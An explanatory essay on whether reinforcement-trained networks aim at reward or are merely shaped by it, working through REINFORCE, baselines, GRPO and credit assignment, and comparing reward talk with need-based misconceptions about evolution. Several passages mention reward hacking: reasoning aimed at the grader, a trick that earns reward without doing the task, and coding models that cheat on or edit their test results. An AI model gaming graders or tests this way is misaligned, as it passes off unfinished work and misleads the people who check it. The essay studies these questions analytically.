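# Do neural networks want reward? Reward as a goal and reward as reinforcement

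## How a reward changes a network

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that higher-scoring kinds of attempts become more frequent. Engineers first used the method on games and control problems. Since about 2022, they have also used it widely on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, first to produce answers that human raters like and later to produce correct ones.

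People often describe a system trained this way as trying to get reward, as a dog tries to get a biscuit. This is called the pursuit picture. In the reinforcement picture, reward is a number that the training procedure uses to strengthen whatever led to it, and the trained system need not represent reward at all, let alone want it. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing why behaviour changes during training with what the finished system aims at. A system that aims at reward and one that aims at the task may behave alike while someone is scoring them, but differently once the scoring stops or they gain access to the grader. Both pictures have to fit the same arithmetic, which is simple enough to do by hand.

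### One episode from start to finish

A neural network is a very large formula. It takes in numbers that encode something, such as a sentence or a position on a board, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs other numbers. The multipliers are the network's weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Everything the network can do depends on the weights, so training a network means changing them. When the outputs are probabilities for the possible actions, the network works as a policy, a rule for choosing an action given the input. In a language model, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an answer is a long sequence of these actions.

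Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, which adjusts its weights to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, including some about AI, training and reward. When reinforcement learning starts, the model therefore already has some probability of taking many different approaches to a task, both good and bad.

An episode is one attempt at a task, including the scoring. Suppose the task is to write a short function that sorts a list of dates. The network computes probabilities for the first token, a random draw picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the input until the answer is complete. A grader then scores the answer. For this task, the grader is a program that runs the function on a few test lists and returns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails; for other tasks, it may be a second model or a person. The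 training procedure, which is separate software from the network and the grader, then uses the answer's text and the reward to compute a small change to the weights. In practice, it does this for a whole batch of episodes at once, and the next episodes run on the slightly changed network.

In the basic case, the network never receives the reward as an input. The grader computes it after the network has finished its answer, and the next request doesn't include it. Only the changed weights carry over from one episode to the next. When practitioners say that a network "gets" a reward of 1, they mean that the training algorithm used a 1 to calculate the weight update. Engineers have also built systems in which a network predicts the reward, plans with such predictions, or takes the reward as an input.

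### The REINFORCE rule

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the rule from which the methods now used on language models descend. In present-day notation, each weight *w* changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\frac{\partial \ln \pi(a)}{\partial w}$$

Here *r* is the reward, and π(*a*) is the probability that the network gave to the action *a* that it took. The learning rate α sets the general size of the steps. The reward is compared with a baseline *b*, which the designer may choose in any way that does not depend on the action just taken. The fraction at the end measures how fast the logarithm of that action's probability changes as the weight changes. Williams called this factor the "characteristic eligibility" of the weight, and called the rule REINFORCE, an acronym that describes the whole product.

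The eligibility gives the direction of weight change that makes the action just taken more likely, and the bracketed term determines how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. Williams describes the reward as broadcast to every unit of the network, but it is used only in the rule for changing weights and is not an input to the units. A unit's output depends on its inputs, its weights and a random draw.

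The smallest useful example has two actions, A and B, and a network with only two weights, one preference score for each action. Both scores start at zero. The softmax function, which language models also use, turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so each action starts at 50%. The eligibility is 1 minus the chosen action's probability for the chosen action's score, and the negative of the other action's probability for the other score. In this example, the learning rate is 1, the baseline is 0, and B gives a reward of 1 while A gives 0.

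Suppose the random draw produces B. Its score rises by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, the score of A falls by 0.5, and the gap between them is now 1. The probability of B becomes 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73.1%. If B comes up again, each score moves by only 0.269, because B was already likely, and the probability rises to 82.3%. A third B would raise it to 86.9%. If A comes up, the reward is zero, so the product is zero and the scores don't change.

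### Why "reward reinforces whatever occurred" is only roughly true

People often summarize the reinforcement picture by saying that reward reinforces whatever occurred before it. This summary fits the example so far, where the baseline is zero, but it doesn't fit when the baseline is nonzero.

If the probabilities start at 50% each again, the baseline is 0.5, and the network draws A, then the reward is 0 and the bracket is −0.5. The score of A falls by 0.25 and the score of B rises by 0.25. The probability of B rises to 62.2%, even though the network has not yet taken B or earned any reward. The table shows the result of one episode for each of three baselines, always starting from equal probabilities.

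| Baseline | Action taken | Reward minus baseline | Probability of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 1 | 73.1% |
| 0 | A | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | B | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| 0.5 | A | −0.5 | 62.2% |
| −1 | B | 2 | 88.1% |
| −1 | A | 1 | 26.9% |

With a baseline of 0.5, the probability of B rises by the same amount whichever action the network takes. Williams noted that, for a unit with two outputs, a baseline anywhere between the two possible rewards always moves the weights toward the better output. With a baseline of −1, the procedure strengthens whichever action the network takes, so a single draw of A lowers the probability of B, the better action, to 26.9%.

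Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied what happens after such a bad start. They used the same two rewards, 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1 and the natural policy gradient, a close relative of REINFORCE. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps each, 5%, 14% or 22% settled on the action with a reward of 0, depending on the learning rate. They call a low baseline "committal" because the network becomes ever more likely to repeat what it has just done. A high baseline tends to shift probability away from recent choices and toward the alternatives, which is slower but makes the network less likely to get stuck.

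The three baselines in the table are equivalent on average. The gap between the scores grows by 1 or 0 in the first pair of rows, by 0.5 on either draw in the second, and by 2 or −1 in the third. The two draws are equally likely, so the average is 0.5 in each case. This is a simple case of the central theorem in Williams's paper: whatever the baseline, the average update never points toward lower expected reward, and if all weights share one learning rate, it points in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The baseline changes only the updates from individual episodes, which are what the slogan is about.

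The effect also occurs outside two-action examples. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 7,500 problems with eight attempts at each. In one version they discarded every correct answer, so training could only make wrong answers less likely. The model's single-attempt accuracy on the test problems still rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. A standard method that used both right and wrong answers reached 76.3%, and training on the correct answers alone reached 74.1%.

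Their explanation is the two-action calculation on a larger scale. When the update lowers the score of a token in a wrong answer, the scores of all other tokens rise in proportion to the probability they already had. Most of the increase therefore goes to continuations that pretraining had made plausible, which for this model were often right. A weaker starting model would presumably improve less, since the method can only raise the probability of continuations the model could already produce.

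Turner corrected the best-known essay on the reinforcement side, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), on this point. The original version described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In a note dated 15 November 2022, Turner withdrew the claim as "not true in general" and wrote instead that training uses reward to make certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The note gives no derivation, but the fourth row of the table could serve as one. A sentence near the end of the essay still describes reward as reinforcing the computations that lead to it. I think the correction changes the reinforcement picture little, because a baseline affects whether a given episode makes its actions more or less likely but gives the network no more access to the reward than before.

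### Four answers to one question

Language models need a baseline that suits each question, because a reward of 1 means little on an easy problem and a lot on a hard one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap way to get one, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The procedure samples several answers to the same question, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their average. The result is the advantage of each answer:

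$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the network writes four versions of the date-sorting function, and they score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5 if we divide by the group size, as the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The other convention, which calculates the standard deviation using one less than the group size, would give advantages of about ±0.87. The update raises the probability of the first and last answers and lowers that of the middle two.

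Real training runs use larger groups and much smaller steps. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and used a learning rate of one millionth, and its model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The full method also caps how much one round of updates can gain from a change in an answer's probability, and it adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the network. Zhu and colleagues point out that the cap limits the size of a step but doesn't change its direction. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still uses the same formula for the advantage, with rewards of 1 and 0 from an automatic checker.

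The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the spread produces larger advantages for questions that nearly every answer gets right or wrong. If only one of the four functions had passed, its advantage would have been 1.73 instead of 1. If all four had passed, every advantage would have been zero. The same reward of 1 can therefore change the network a lot, moderately or not at all, depending on what the other answers earned. Anyone who thinks of reward as a treat should find it strange that the network learns nothing from four passes out of four, the best possible result.

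Models of this kind usually write out some reasoning before the answer, and the two functions that passed could have come from different reasoning. Suppose the reasoning in the first answer is about the user, who probably has dates in several formats and needs all of them sorted, while the reasoning in the fourth is about the grader, whose tests probably include several formats. Both lead to equally good code. The grader tests only the code, so both answers score 1, and every token in them, including the reasoning, gets an advantage of +1. Both ways of thinking therefore become more likely on similar requests.

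Geodesic, an AI safety research group, built a toy model of this situation in 2026. The model has three "cognitive patterns". One mostly fails the task, one completes it in order to help the user, and one completes it in order to score well. The second and third succeed equally often in training, so they have the same advantage. Geodesic ran the training from different starting mixtures of these two, and the curves of task success were indistinguishable, although the networks ended up with different mixtures inside. Geodesic cautions that a toy model does not prove that language models behave this way. It does show that a score computed from the outcome alone cannot distinguish between two motives that produce the same outcome. Which motive spreads over long training then depends on other things, such as how common each was at the start and whether they in fact succeed equally often.

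### Dividing the credit

An answer may be thousands of tokens long, and only some of them contributed to its success. Credit assignment is how the update divides responsibility for the outcome among the actions and computations that came before it.

The basic methods hardly divide credit among the actions at all. GRPO in its usual form gives every token of an answer the same advantage. Williams had already noted that the version of REINFORCE for longer episodes spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps and is especially slow. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, shows how crude this has become now that models work as agents, calling tools and reading the results. Such episodes run from ten to more than a hundred turns. In one reported set-up for repairing software, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an episode fails because of one wrong tool call at the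 third turn, dozens of correct actions afterwards get the same penalty as the mistake.

It works anyway because the errors tend to cancel. A phrase that appears as often in good answers as in bad ones is pushed up about as often as down, while a step that helps appears more often in good answers. This difference accumulates over many episodes. It may take very many, and Zhang counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 that try to do better. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a variant that scores each step of the reasoning, so that a token gets credit only for the steps that end after it.

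The update assigns credit based on what went together with reward in the sampled episodes, without establishing what caused the success. Zhang proves that a record of texts, actions and rewards can be insufficient to determine even whether an action helped or hurt, if something outside the record varied along with the action.

The update also differs from weight to weight, because each weight has its own eligibility. In the simplest network that Williams treats, the change to a weight is proportional to the input that arrived through it, so a weight whose input was zero does not change. The slogan is therefore partly right, since updates fall on the parts of the network that were active during the episode, though they may weaken those parts as well as strengthen them.

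Turner explains credit assignment with the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment then identifies the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", and makes them more likely in similar situations. Thoughts about reward are strengthened only if the person was having them. This describes a more precise process than GRPO, which adjusts the probability of the whole answer without identifying which parts earned the reward. Turner also grants that weight changes may not translate neatly into English. The point about thoughts of reward holds up better for GRPO, because an update can directly make reasoning about the grader more likely only if some sampled answer contained it.

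Suppose the small example had a third action, C, with a reward of 100. As long as the network never takes C, that reward enters no calculation, and every update would be the same if C's reward were zero. C may still gain or lose a little probability when the probabilities of the other actions change, as B did in the fourth row of the table, but its high reward plays no part in that change.

Rarity has nearly the same effect. An answer with a probability of one in ten thousand will appear in about one of every 160 groups of 64 answers. In Geodesic's model, the average push on an action is its advantage multiplied by its probability, so for a long time a rare action with a high reward can become less likely relative to a common one with a lower reward. Geodesic's example compares honest work that succeeds 80% of the time with a trick that always earns the reward without doing the task. If both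 start out equally likely, the network learns the trick. If the trick starts out rare enough, the network learns the honest solution first, and in the idealized version without random sampling it switches to the trick only after much longer training.

### What the procedure maximizes

Reinforcement learning is, in one valid sense, about maximizing reward. Williams states the objective as searching all possible settings of the weights for one at which the expected reward is highest. The theorem about average updates supports this description, since the procedure tends to increase expected reward. But Williams notes that even where the average movement is always toward the best action, there is some chance of settling on a worse one, as happened in some of the runs of Chung and colleagues.

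The objective, however, belongs to the training procedure and concerns the weights over many updates. A policy takes an input and uses the current weights to compute probabilities for actions. Whether anything in that computation represents reward depends on the particular network, and the theorem does not settle it. Williams stresses that REINFORCE follows the gradient of expected reward without computing an estimate of that gradient or storing the information needed to compute one. If the procedure can do this without representing the gradient it follows, it is hard to see why the network would have to represent reward.

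We can check this difference in the two-action network. After two rewarded choices of B, it chooses B 82.3% of the time. If the rewards are then reversed, choosing A gives a reward of 1 and choosing B gives none. With a baseline of zero, an unrewarded B doesn't change the network, so it keeps choosing B with the same probability until it happens to choose A. The chance of ten Bs in a row is about one in seven. The first A lowers the probability of B to 47.3% in a single update. If the engineers had stopped training before the reversal, the network would have kept its preference for B indefinitely.

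A network of two numbers is too small to have a goal, but a large language model is not, and before its first episode it has already been trained on a lot of text about graders and rewards. It might work out what the grader will accept and choose its answer for that reason, or it might just try to put the dates in order. The rule uses only the tokens, their probabilities and the score, so in either case it would adjust the network to raise the expected score.

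## What observers, textbooks and researchers say about reward

People who watch a program learn by reinforcement readily talk about what it wants. They mostly mean that it wants to do the task, and whether they say it wants reward seems to depend on what the researchers have shown them. Experts' beliefs are harder to determine, because the standard sentences about maximizing reward can describe either the training procedure or the trained network.

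### Watching a program learn

Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, started with nine people, five of them students who already knew something about reinforcement learning. Each watched recordings of a program learning to cross a frozen lake, a grid of ice tiles with holes in it, and thought aloud. The researchers first gave everyone a short introduction to reinforcement learning and asked them to imagine teaching the program. They then asked what was going on "in the brain of the agent" and why it was doing what it did. ("Agent" is the field's word for whatever is learning and acting.)

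The nine people made 264 separate statements, and nearly half of these fell under four themes.

| Theme | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 23 | "It is trying to avoid the ice" |
| Knowledge | 36 | "he knows exactly which tiles to not step onto" |
| Decision making | 50 | "It is just trying out different moves" |
| Learning mechanisms | 18 | "it is just mapping certain actions to certain states" |

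The last example is close to the truth, since the program was a table with one number for each move from each tile. Other participants attributed more personality to it. One thought it wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although nothing in the reward concerned safety.

Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge that asking about an agent's brain invites answers about a mind, and they suspect that the little human-like figure on the screen also had an effect. For a second study, with 34 people recruited online, they dropped the brain question, replaced the figure with a cone-shaped cleaning robot, and added a robot arm that pushes a box of medicine across a table. Each person watched six clips and answered an open question on each of the four themes after every clip, for a total of 816 responses. The new questions, such as "What goals do you think the robot has in this video?", still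 presupposed a good deal. A briefing had also told participants what the robot was supposed to do and what earned it a reward.

Of the 365 statements about goals, 276 concerned the outcome of the task, such as "find the dirt and clean it". Another 55 were about doing it quickly or accurately, 13 were about getting to know the surroundings, and four said that the robot had no goal. None of the researchers' categories had reward as the goal. Feedback, including reward and punishment, was the largest category under the separate question of how the robot learns, with 81 statements.

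These participants therefore used reward to explain how the robot changed and the task to explain what it wanted, which is roughly the distinction missing from the view that networks pursue reward. But the briefing may explain much of this result, since someone who has just read that a robot should clean up dirt will probably write that it wants to clean up dirt.

An earlier experiment got a different result by showing people different information. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had 124 students with no training in AI watch a program play a simple strategy game. Two of the four groups saw bars beside each possible move, which the researchers described as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future". All the students then explained how the program made its decisions. Forty-six wrote that its overall objective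 was to maximize its score, and 36 of them had seen the bars. The researchers treated this as one of four basic facts about the program when they marked the answers, and gave it a quarter of the marks.

The answer was fair for this program, which estimated the future score of each possible attack and chose the attack with the highest estimate. Predicted reward therefore affected every choice. The table in the frozen-lake study worked in a similar way. A network trained with REINFORCE need not compute such predictions, but nobody could see the difference by watching it play. The students who wrote about scores had mostly been looking at scores, just as Hilpert's participants had been reading about dirt and furniture. We can't learn from either study how often people without such cues would say that a program pursues reward.

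### Rewards as messages

People's assumptions about reward also show in how they hand it out. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-year-old whose parents give him candy for using the toilet. He might conclude that the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that using the toilet must be correct because his parents rewarded it. Ho and colleagues call teaching for the first kind of learner "reinforcement" and teaching for the second kind "communication". The first term is confusing here, because a child who uses the toilet to get candy is what the pursuit picture describes.

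They built a small computer game to tell the two apart. A dog starts in the bottom left corner of a nine-tile garden and should walk up twice and then right twice into the house, staying off the four flower-bed tiles at the bottom right. After each step, the participant chooses a response on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1).

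Most people naturally praise each correct step and scold each wrong one. Suppose praise counts as 0.5 and scolding as −0.5. The dog walks up, up and right, and is praised for each step. It then takes two steps down into the flower bed and is scolded for both. Finally, it steps left, out of the bed and back to where it started, and is praised again. The loop earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1, and the dog can repeat it for as long as the game lasts. A dog that cared only about the total would keep circling and put off going into the house. Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle.

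In the first experiment, 39 people each responded to 24 single steps by 24 different dogs. Their average responses made the loop worth +1.20, and 36 of the 39 made at least one loop profitable. Thirty-five of them said that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all, so they did not think dogs were indifferent to praise. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier account of the same experiment, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found only one participant whose pattern of feedback suited a reward-maximizing learner.

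People might mean praise as a message but biscuits and shocks as incentives. Ho and colleagues tested this with another 80 people. Half could use only physical responses, such as a rub or a tap, and half could use only words. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

People might still change how they give feedback once they saw a learner going round in circles. In three further studies with 180 participants each, the dog (or, in one study, a four-year-old boy called Alex) actually learned from the feedback over ten simulated days. One of six learning programs controlled the learner. Two of the programs treated feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted, and the other four learned to increase their total reward. The researchers promised participants a bonus that depended on how well the learner did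 alone afterwards.

Participants taught every kind of learner to stay on the path. The programs that interpreted feedback also learned to go into the house, while those that maximized it tended to walk back and forth collecting praise. Ho and colleagues found no sign that participants cut their rewards in response, and in two of the three studies participants gave slightly more to some of the learners that were exploiting them. All six programs could learn the task when simulated teachers punished detours and gave a large reward only at the house.

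People expect a dog to like treats, but they do not plan for a dog that will do whatever brings the most treats. This suggests that ordinary people do not apply the pursuit picture consistently. Their behaviour fits the reinforcement picture no better, because they teach as if the learner could work out what they meant, whereas an update rule raises or lowers probabilities regardless of why anyone gave the reward.

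Circling reveals little about a learner's goals. Some of the programs that exploited the rewards by going round in circles planned ahead using a map of the garden, while others had no map and formed habits by trial and error. All of this evidence comes from people teaching a cartoon dog or child, and they may expect less understanding from something they know to be a neural network.

### Explanations for beginners

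Current teaching material often describes reward both as a goal and as reinforcement within the same lesson. *‘Try, Score, Change’* (Gwern, 2026), written largely by two language models, explains reinforcement learning to children in very short words. Near the beginning, it says that "The brain wants the most score it can get" and compares the program to a dog that sits to get a treat. A few paragraphs later, it describes the score differently, as "just a count that tells us how to change the brain."

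The later explanation of REINFORCE keeps to this account. It asks children to imagine a shelf of jars, one for each connection in the network, with more stones in the jars for stronger connections. After a good run, someone adds stones to the jars that helped, and after a bad run, they take stones out. Nothing in this analogy wants a score, so a child who remembers it will understand the method differently from one who remembers the dog. Gwern gives no data on which analogy children remember.

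In another lesson, the pupils themselves want the score. *Jumpy* (Vielsack, Landman and Kohn, 2026) has 11- and 12-year-olds play the part of the AI in a video game where cups of hot chocolate collect marshmallows. Each marshmallow adds five or ten points, depending on its colour, and each move subtracts one. Nobody explains the rules, so pupils have to infer the aim from the score and then agree on a strategy for getting as many points as possible.

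The game gives pupils a good feel for exploring without instructions. But they can see the score as they play and choose their moves to raise it, so the game's design makes them seek reward. Vielsack and colleagues recognize part of this mismatch, noting that pupils use logic and revise a strategy as a whole, while a program improves gradually. More than 120 pupils took part in the evaluation, and those who had played reported being more familiar with the concepts afterwards, though they could have felt this whether they understood reward as a goal or as reinforcement.

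In *ARtonomous* (2022), 15 middle-school pupils trained a virtual robot and then explained what reinforcement learning is. Fourteen described an agent that learns from rewards, penalties or experience and applies what it learns in new situations, and 11 mentioned that it chooses an action and receives a reward or penalty. A 12-year-old wrote that the point was for it to "try to do the right thing next time", which makes the program's aim doing the right thing rather than getting reward. Four pupils also counted their own learning as reinforcement learning.

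In *TrainYourSnakeAI*, Hinojosa, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had 71 pupils set the rewards for a program learning to play Snake. Of the 50 who were new to reinforcement learning, 30 could describe it adequately afterwards. Both "it learns from rewards" and "it tries to get rewards" might have counted as adequate, so the result may not show which one the pupils believed.

### The textbook sentences

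In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner relies heavily on the experts' wording to make his case against them. He opens with the definition of reinforcement learning in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". An appendix adds quotations from the top Google Scholar results for "reinforcement learning". In one survey, the agent's job is to find a policy that "maximizes some long-run measure of ...". Another describes animals as learning to choose actions "to obtain rewards and avoid punishments".

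Turner takes such sentences to express the belief that trained systems try to maximize reward, for which the textbooks offer little or no evidence. The researcher Steve Byrnes had suggested more charitably that experts sometimes talk sloppily. Turner thinks many of them are wrong, and cites himself as an example: "I did my PhD on RL theory, and I still believed it."

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that fewer people make this mistake than Turner thinks, though he admitted to having made it once. Ngo attributes the confusion to the word "agent", which can mean either the learning algorithm or the policy it produces. It is correct to say that the algorithm's objective is reward, but this does not establish what the policy aims at.

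The first survey's wording supports Ngo. It describes the agent's job as finding a policy, and the agent can hardly be the policy it finds, so "agent" there must include the learning procedure. Sutton and Barto's definition is also easy to read as stating a problem for an algorithm to solve, much as Williams did. The sentence about animals is harder to read this way because the animals do the choosing. A hungry animal may well want the food, but that would not make the sentence true of a network.

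Other writers use these terms just as loosely. Anderson and colleagues write that the agent's goal was to maximize its score, and Hilpert and colleagues write that such agents are designed to optimize cumulative reward. Both statements are defensible for the programs they used, but a reader who applies them to a language model will conclude that it pursues reward without having seen an argument for it.

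### Who actually believes it

Turner's encounter with Yoshua Bengio is of interest because an author's predictions are better evidence than an author's definitions. Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, gave a talk at a workshop on AI alignment. In a later note on the essay, Turner reports objecting to a slide about reward maximization and finding Bengio "incredulous". A commenter suggested that the two had misunderstood each other, because Bengio meant the objective of training and Turner meant the aims of the trained policy. Turner replied that the talk made claims about how trained policies would behave in situations unlike their training. Turner adds that Bengio later seemed to back down, though in a way that was hard to reconcile with the slides.

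Only Turner's account of this exchange is recorded there. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that Bengio was confused, because the next slide cited a paper arguing that advanced agents would interfere with the source of their reward. Someone persuaded by an argument that trained networks will seek reward may be wrong, but the mistake would be in the argument.

Olli Järviniemi made this distinction in a review of the essay. Järviniemi wrote that some people think networks aim at reward "by definition or by design", when this is a substantial claim that needs support, and admitted having been one of them. Järviniemi withdrew the review for a time, then restored it and clarified that some forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and that models that cheat on programming tests are already an example, but that none of this follows from the meaning of the word "reward".

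No published survey appears to have measured how many researchers think a trained network pursues reward by definition, so both sides generalize from the people they have talked to and the papers they have read. Turner has met several alignment researchers who already understood that reward need not be a network's goal, and he cites an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, that distinguishes being optimized by a reward from optimizing for it. Some readers thought that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how a trained system's goals can differ from its training objective, had already made this distinction clear to the field. Others agreed that they often had to explain it, even to colleagues who accepted it when asked directly but then reasoned as if they didn't.

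Ngo predicted that most researchers would give sensible answers if asked separately about the target of the algorithm and the target of the trained policy. A survey could check this. It would also need to present a concrete case, such as a coding model that discovers how to edit its own test results, and ask what the model will do and why. Researchers could make the same forecast for very different reasons. One might expect the model to edit the results because it was trained on reward, and another because pretraining taught it about graders.

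## Need-based explanation and whether the reward picture is one

Many biology students know that a species came to suit its surroundings but think this happened because the species needed it to. This need-based explanation treats the need for a trait as its cause. Kelemen (2012) notes that studies of older students and adults repeatedly find specific misconceptions about natural selection, even after teaching. Many of these misconceptions center on the belief that organisms have their present traits because those traits help them survive.

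In comments to New Hampshire Public Radio (2014), Kelemen described two common forms of the mistake. Some people think natural selection transforms animals to give them the body parts they need, and others think animals transform themselves through their own efforts. Both views assume that individual animals change. Natural selection instead changes the make-up of a population, because some kinds of animal leave more offspring than others. Someone who says that a network improves because it wants reward may be making a similar mistake.

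### Four explanations of a larger beak

For *A Conceptual Guide to Natural History Museum Visitors’ Understanding of Evolution* (2010), Evans, Spiegel and colleagues asked 32 visitors at three museums in the American Midwest to explain seven cases of biological change. The interviewers did not mention evolution. In one case, scientists measured the beaks of one kind of finch on a Galápagos island and found that most were small. A drought then killed most of the plants whose small seeds the birds ate, and the only common seeds left were tough ones that took a large beak to open. When the scientists returned a few years later, most beaks were large.

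People can explain the finches' larger beaks in at least four ways. A need-based explanation is that the finches developed larger beaks because they needed them to eat. A desire-based explanation is that they wanted larger beaks and changed accordingly. An effort-based explanation is that their beaks grew because they worked hard at the tough seeds. The correct explanation is selection. Some finches already had larger beaks, more of these birds survived the drought, and their chicks inherited the trait, so larger beaks became more common without any individual bird's beak having to grow.

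Fifty-three percent of visitors gave a goal-directed answer about the finches, and 44% mentioned selection. Most of the goal-directed answers were need-based. For example, one visitor said that for the birds to survive, "their body parts had to adjust". The category also included the less common idea that an organism develops toward a built-in end. Two-thirds of visitors combined an evolutionary idea with an intuitive one in the same answer.

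Evans and colleagues put desires and efforts into a single "intentional" category, so we can't tell how common each was. Fewer than 20% of the visitors gave intentional answers, such as that the birds "had to try and work harder, probably, to develop their beaks". Intentional answers are also hard to separate from need-based ones. The visitor who spoke of body parts adjusting compared the beaks to giraffes' necks, which "probably grew long as they reached" for the treetops. That sounds like effort, but the researchers present it as a typical goal-directed answer.

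Even young children can tell need from desire in simple cases. Evans and colleagues cite earlier work in which six- and seven-year-olds reasoned that people and animals breathe because they need to, not because they want to. Among the museum visitors, though, those who gave more need-based answers also tended to give more intentional ones (correlation 0.52). Visitors who appealed more often to selection gave fewer goal-directed answers. One visitor explained the finches by selection while rejecting evolution on religious grounds. This visitor said there had probably been a few larger beaks all along, and the small-beaked birds had died because they couldn't get food.

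People are drawn to need-based explanations even when they can see the correct answer. *Diagnostic of students' misconceptions using the Biological Concepts Instrument (BCI)* cites a multiple-choice question about why three species of lizards varied in body size. Only 33.7% of the students chose the correct answer, random genetic changes and sexual recombination. A tempting wrong answer was that the lizards needed to change to survive.

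### When a purpose is a legitimate explanation

If you ask why we have a heart, both students and scientists will probably answer, "In order to pump blood." Kampourakis (2020), in *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, argues that this answer can be correct, although researchers often classify purpose-based answers as misconceptions.

Suppose green and brown beetles live in a brown habitat, and birds eat the beetles they can see. The brown colour hides beetles from the birds, so brown beetles survive more often and leave more offspring, until the whole population is brown. Concealment is therefore a cause of the population's colour, and we can legitimately say that the beetles are brown in order to be hidden. Like a need-based explanation, this one cites what the trait does, but it differs in referring to what the colour did for earlier beetles and how this left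 more brown beetles in the population.

Kampourakis distinguishes three explanations that the sentence "Structure A exists in order to perform function B" could express. A designer may have intended the function, the organisms may have needed it, or selection may have favoured the structure because the function gave its bearers an advantage. For organisms, only selection is a legitimate explanation. Design is the right explanation for an aeroplane's wings, because engineers made them for flying. Need is not the right explanation in either case. Kampourakis therefore attributes the error to the "design stance", an intuitive tendency, found even in people without religious beliefs, to see living things as if they were made for a purpose.

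Need can't explain why organisms have the traits they do, because organisms lack many things they need. Dolphins and sharks both live under water, where gills are useful, but only sharks have them. Dolphins have lungs because their ancestors lived on land. Kampourakis recalls a film in which two orcas separated a newborn whale from its mother and pushed it under until it drowned, which could not have happened if whales had gills.

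The philosopher Cummins objected to explaining traits by their functions because competing versions of a trait usually have the same function. For example, small beaks also open seeds, but large ones were better at opening the seeds that were left. Kampourakis notes that philosophers have since suggested combining the study of what a trait does now with the study of how selection produced it. The case for selection explanations is partly practical. Kampourakis would rather teach students the legitimate kind of purpose because they will find purposes in nature anyway, but whether they can learn the difference has yet to be tested.

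If a purpose can be shorthand for selection, someone who agrees with a sentence worded in terms of purpose may still understand evolution well. Betz, Leffers and colleagues (2018) coded 45 undergraduate biology lectures and found intuitive wording throughout, especially wording that takes humans as the model for other living things. They wanted to know whether it contributes to students' misconceptions, but the lecturers themselves presumably knew how natural selection works. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* describes a view, with roots in Kant, that talk of an organism's wants, needs and strategies is deliberate shorthand for causes that would take too long to spell out each time.

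Agreement is still some evidence of a misconception. *yEvo* (2024), an evaluation of a laboratory course for high-school students, asked 41 of them whether microbes develop mutations in order to become resistant to an antibiotic, and why. Those who agreed were more likely to describe the mutation as serving a purpose. The claim that microbes mutate in order to become resistant is also harder to defend as shorthand, because selection can explain why resistant microbes become common but not why the mutation arose. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* reports that even physical scientists accept more unwarranted purpose explanations when they have to answer quickly, which shorthand does not easily explain either. Asking people for their reasons is more informative than counting their phrases, and this applies equally to researchers who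 say that a model wants reward.

### Why the network picks B more often

In the small network with two actions, two rewarded draws of B were enough to make B the usual choice. Each explanation of the finches' beaks has a counterpart here.

| Explanation | Why the network now picks B more often |
|---|---|
| Need-based | It needed reward, so it developed a preference for B |
| Desire-based | It wanted reward and saw that B would bring it |
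| Effort-based | It kept trying until it had mastered B |
| Selection | Random draws produced B, reward followed, and the updates made B more probable |

Only the selection explanation matches the calculation. With a baseline of zero, a network that gets no reward stays exactly as it was, whereas a finch that gets no food dies, so it is hard to say what the network would need reward for. The network is also too small to want anything. It doesn't try harder after a failure either, since it computes its probabilities the same way every time.

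Reasoning from need also leads to wrong forecasts. A large reward for an action that the network never takes has no effect on the network, much as dolphins have not evolved gills, useful as gills would be to them. The network also learns nothing from GRPO when all its answers to a question fail, although that is when it has the most room to improve. People make need-based forecasts about evolution too. According to *How and why we should move beyond natural selection in museums*, some visitors to the Smithsonian's Hall of Human Origins concluded that humans will adapt biologically to climate change.

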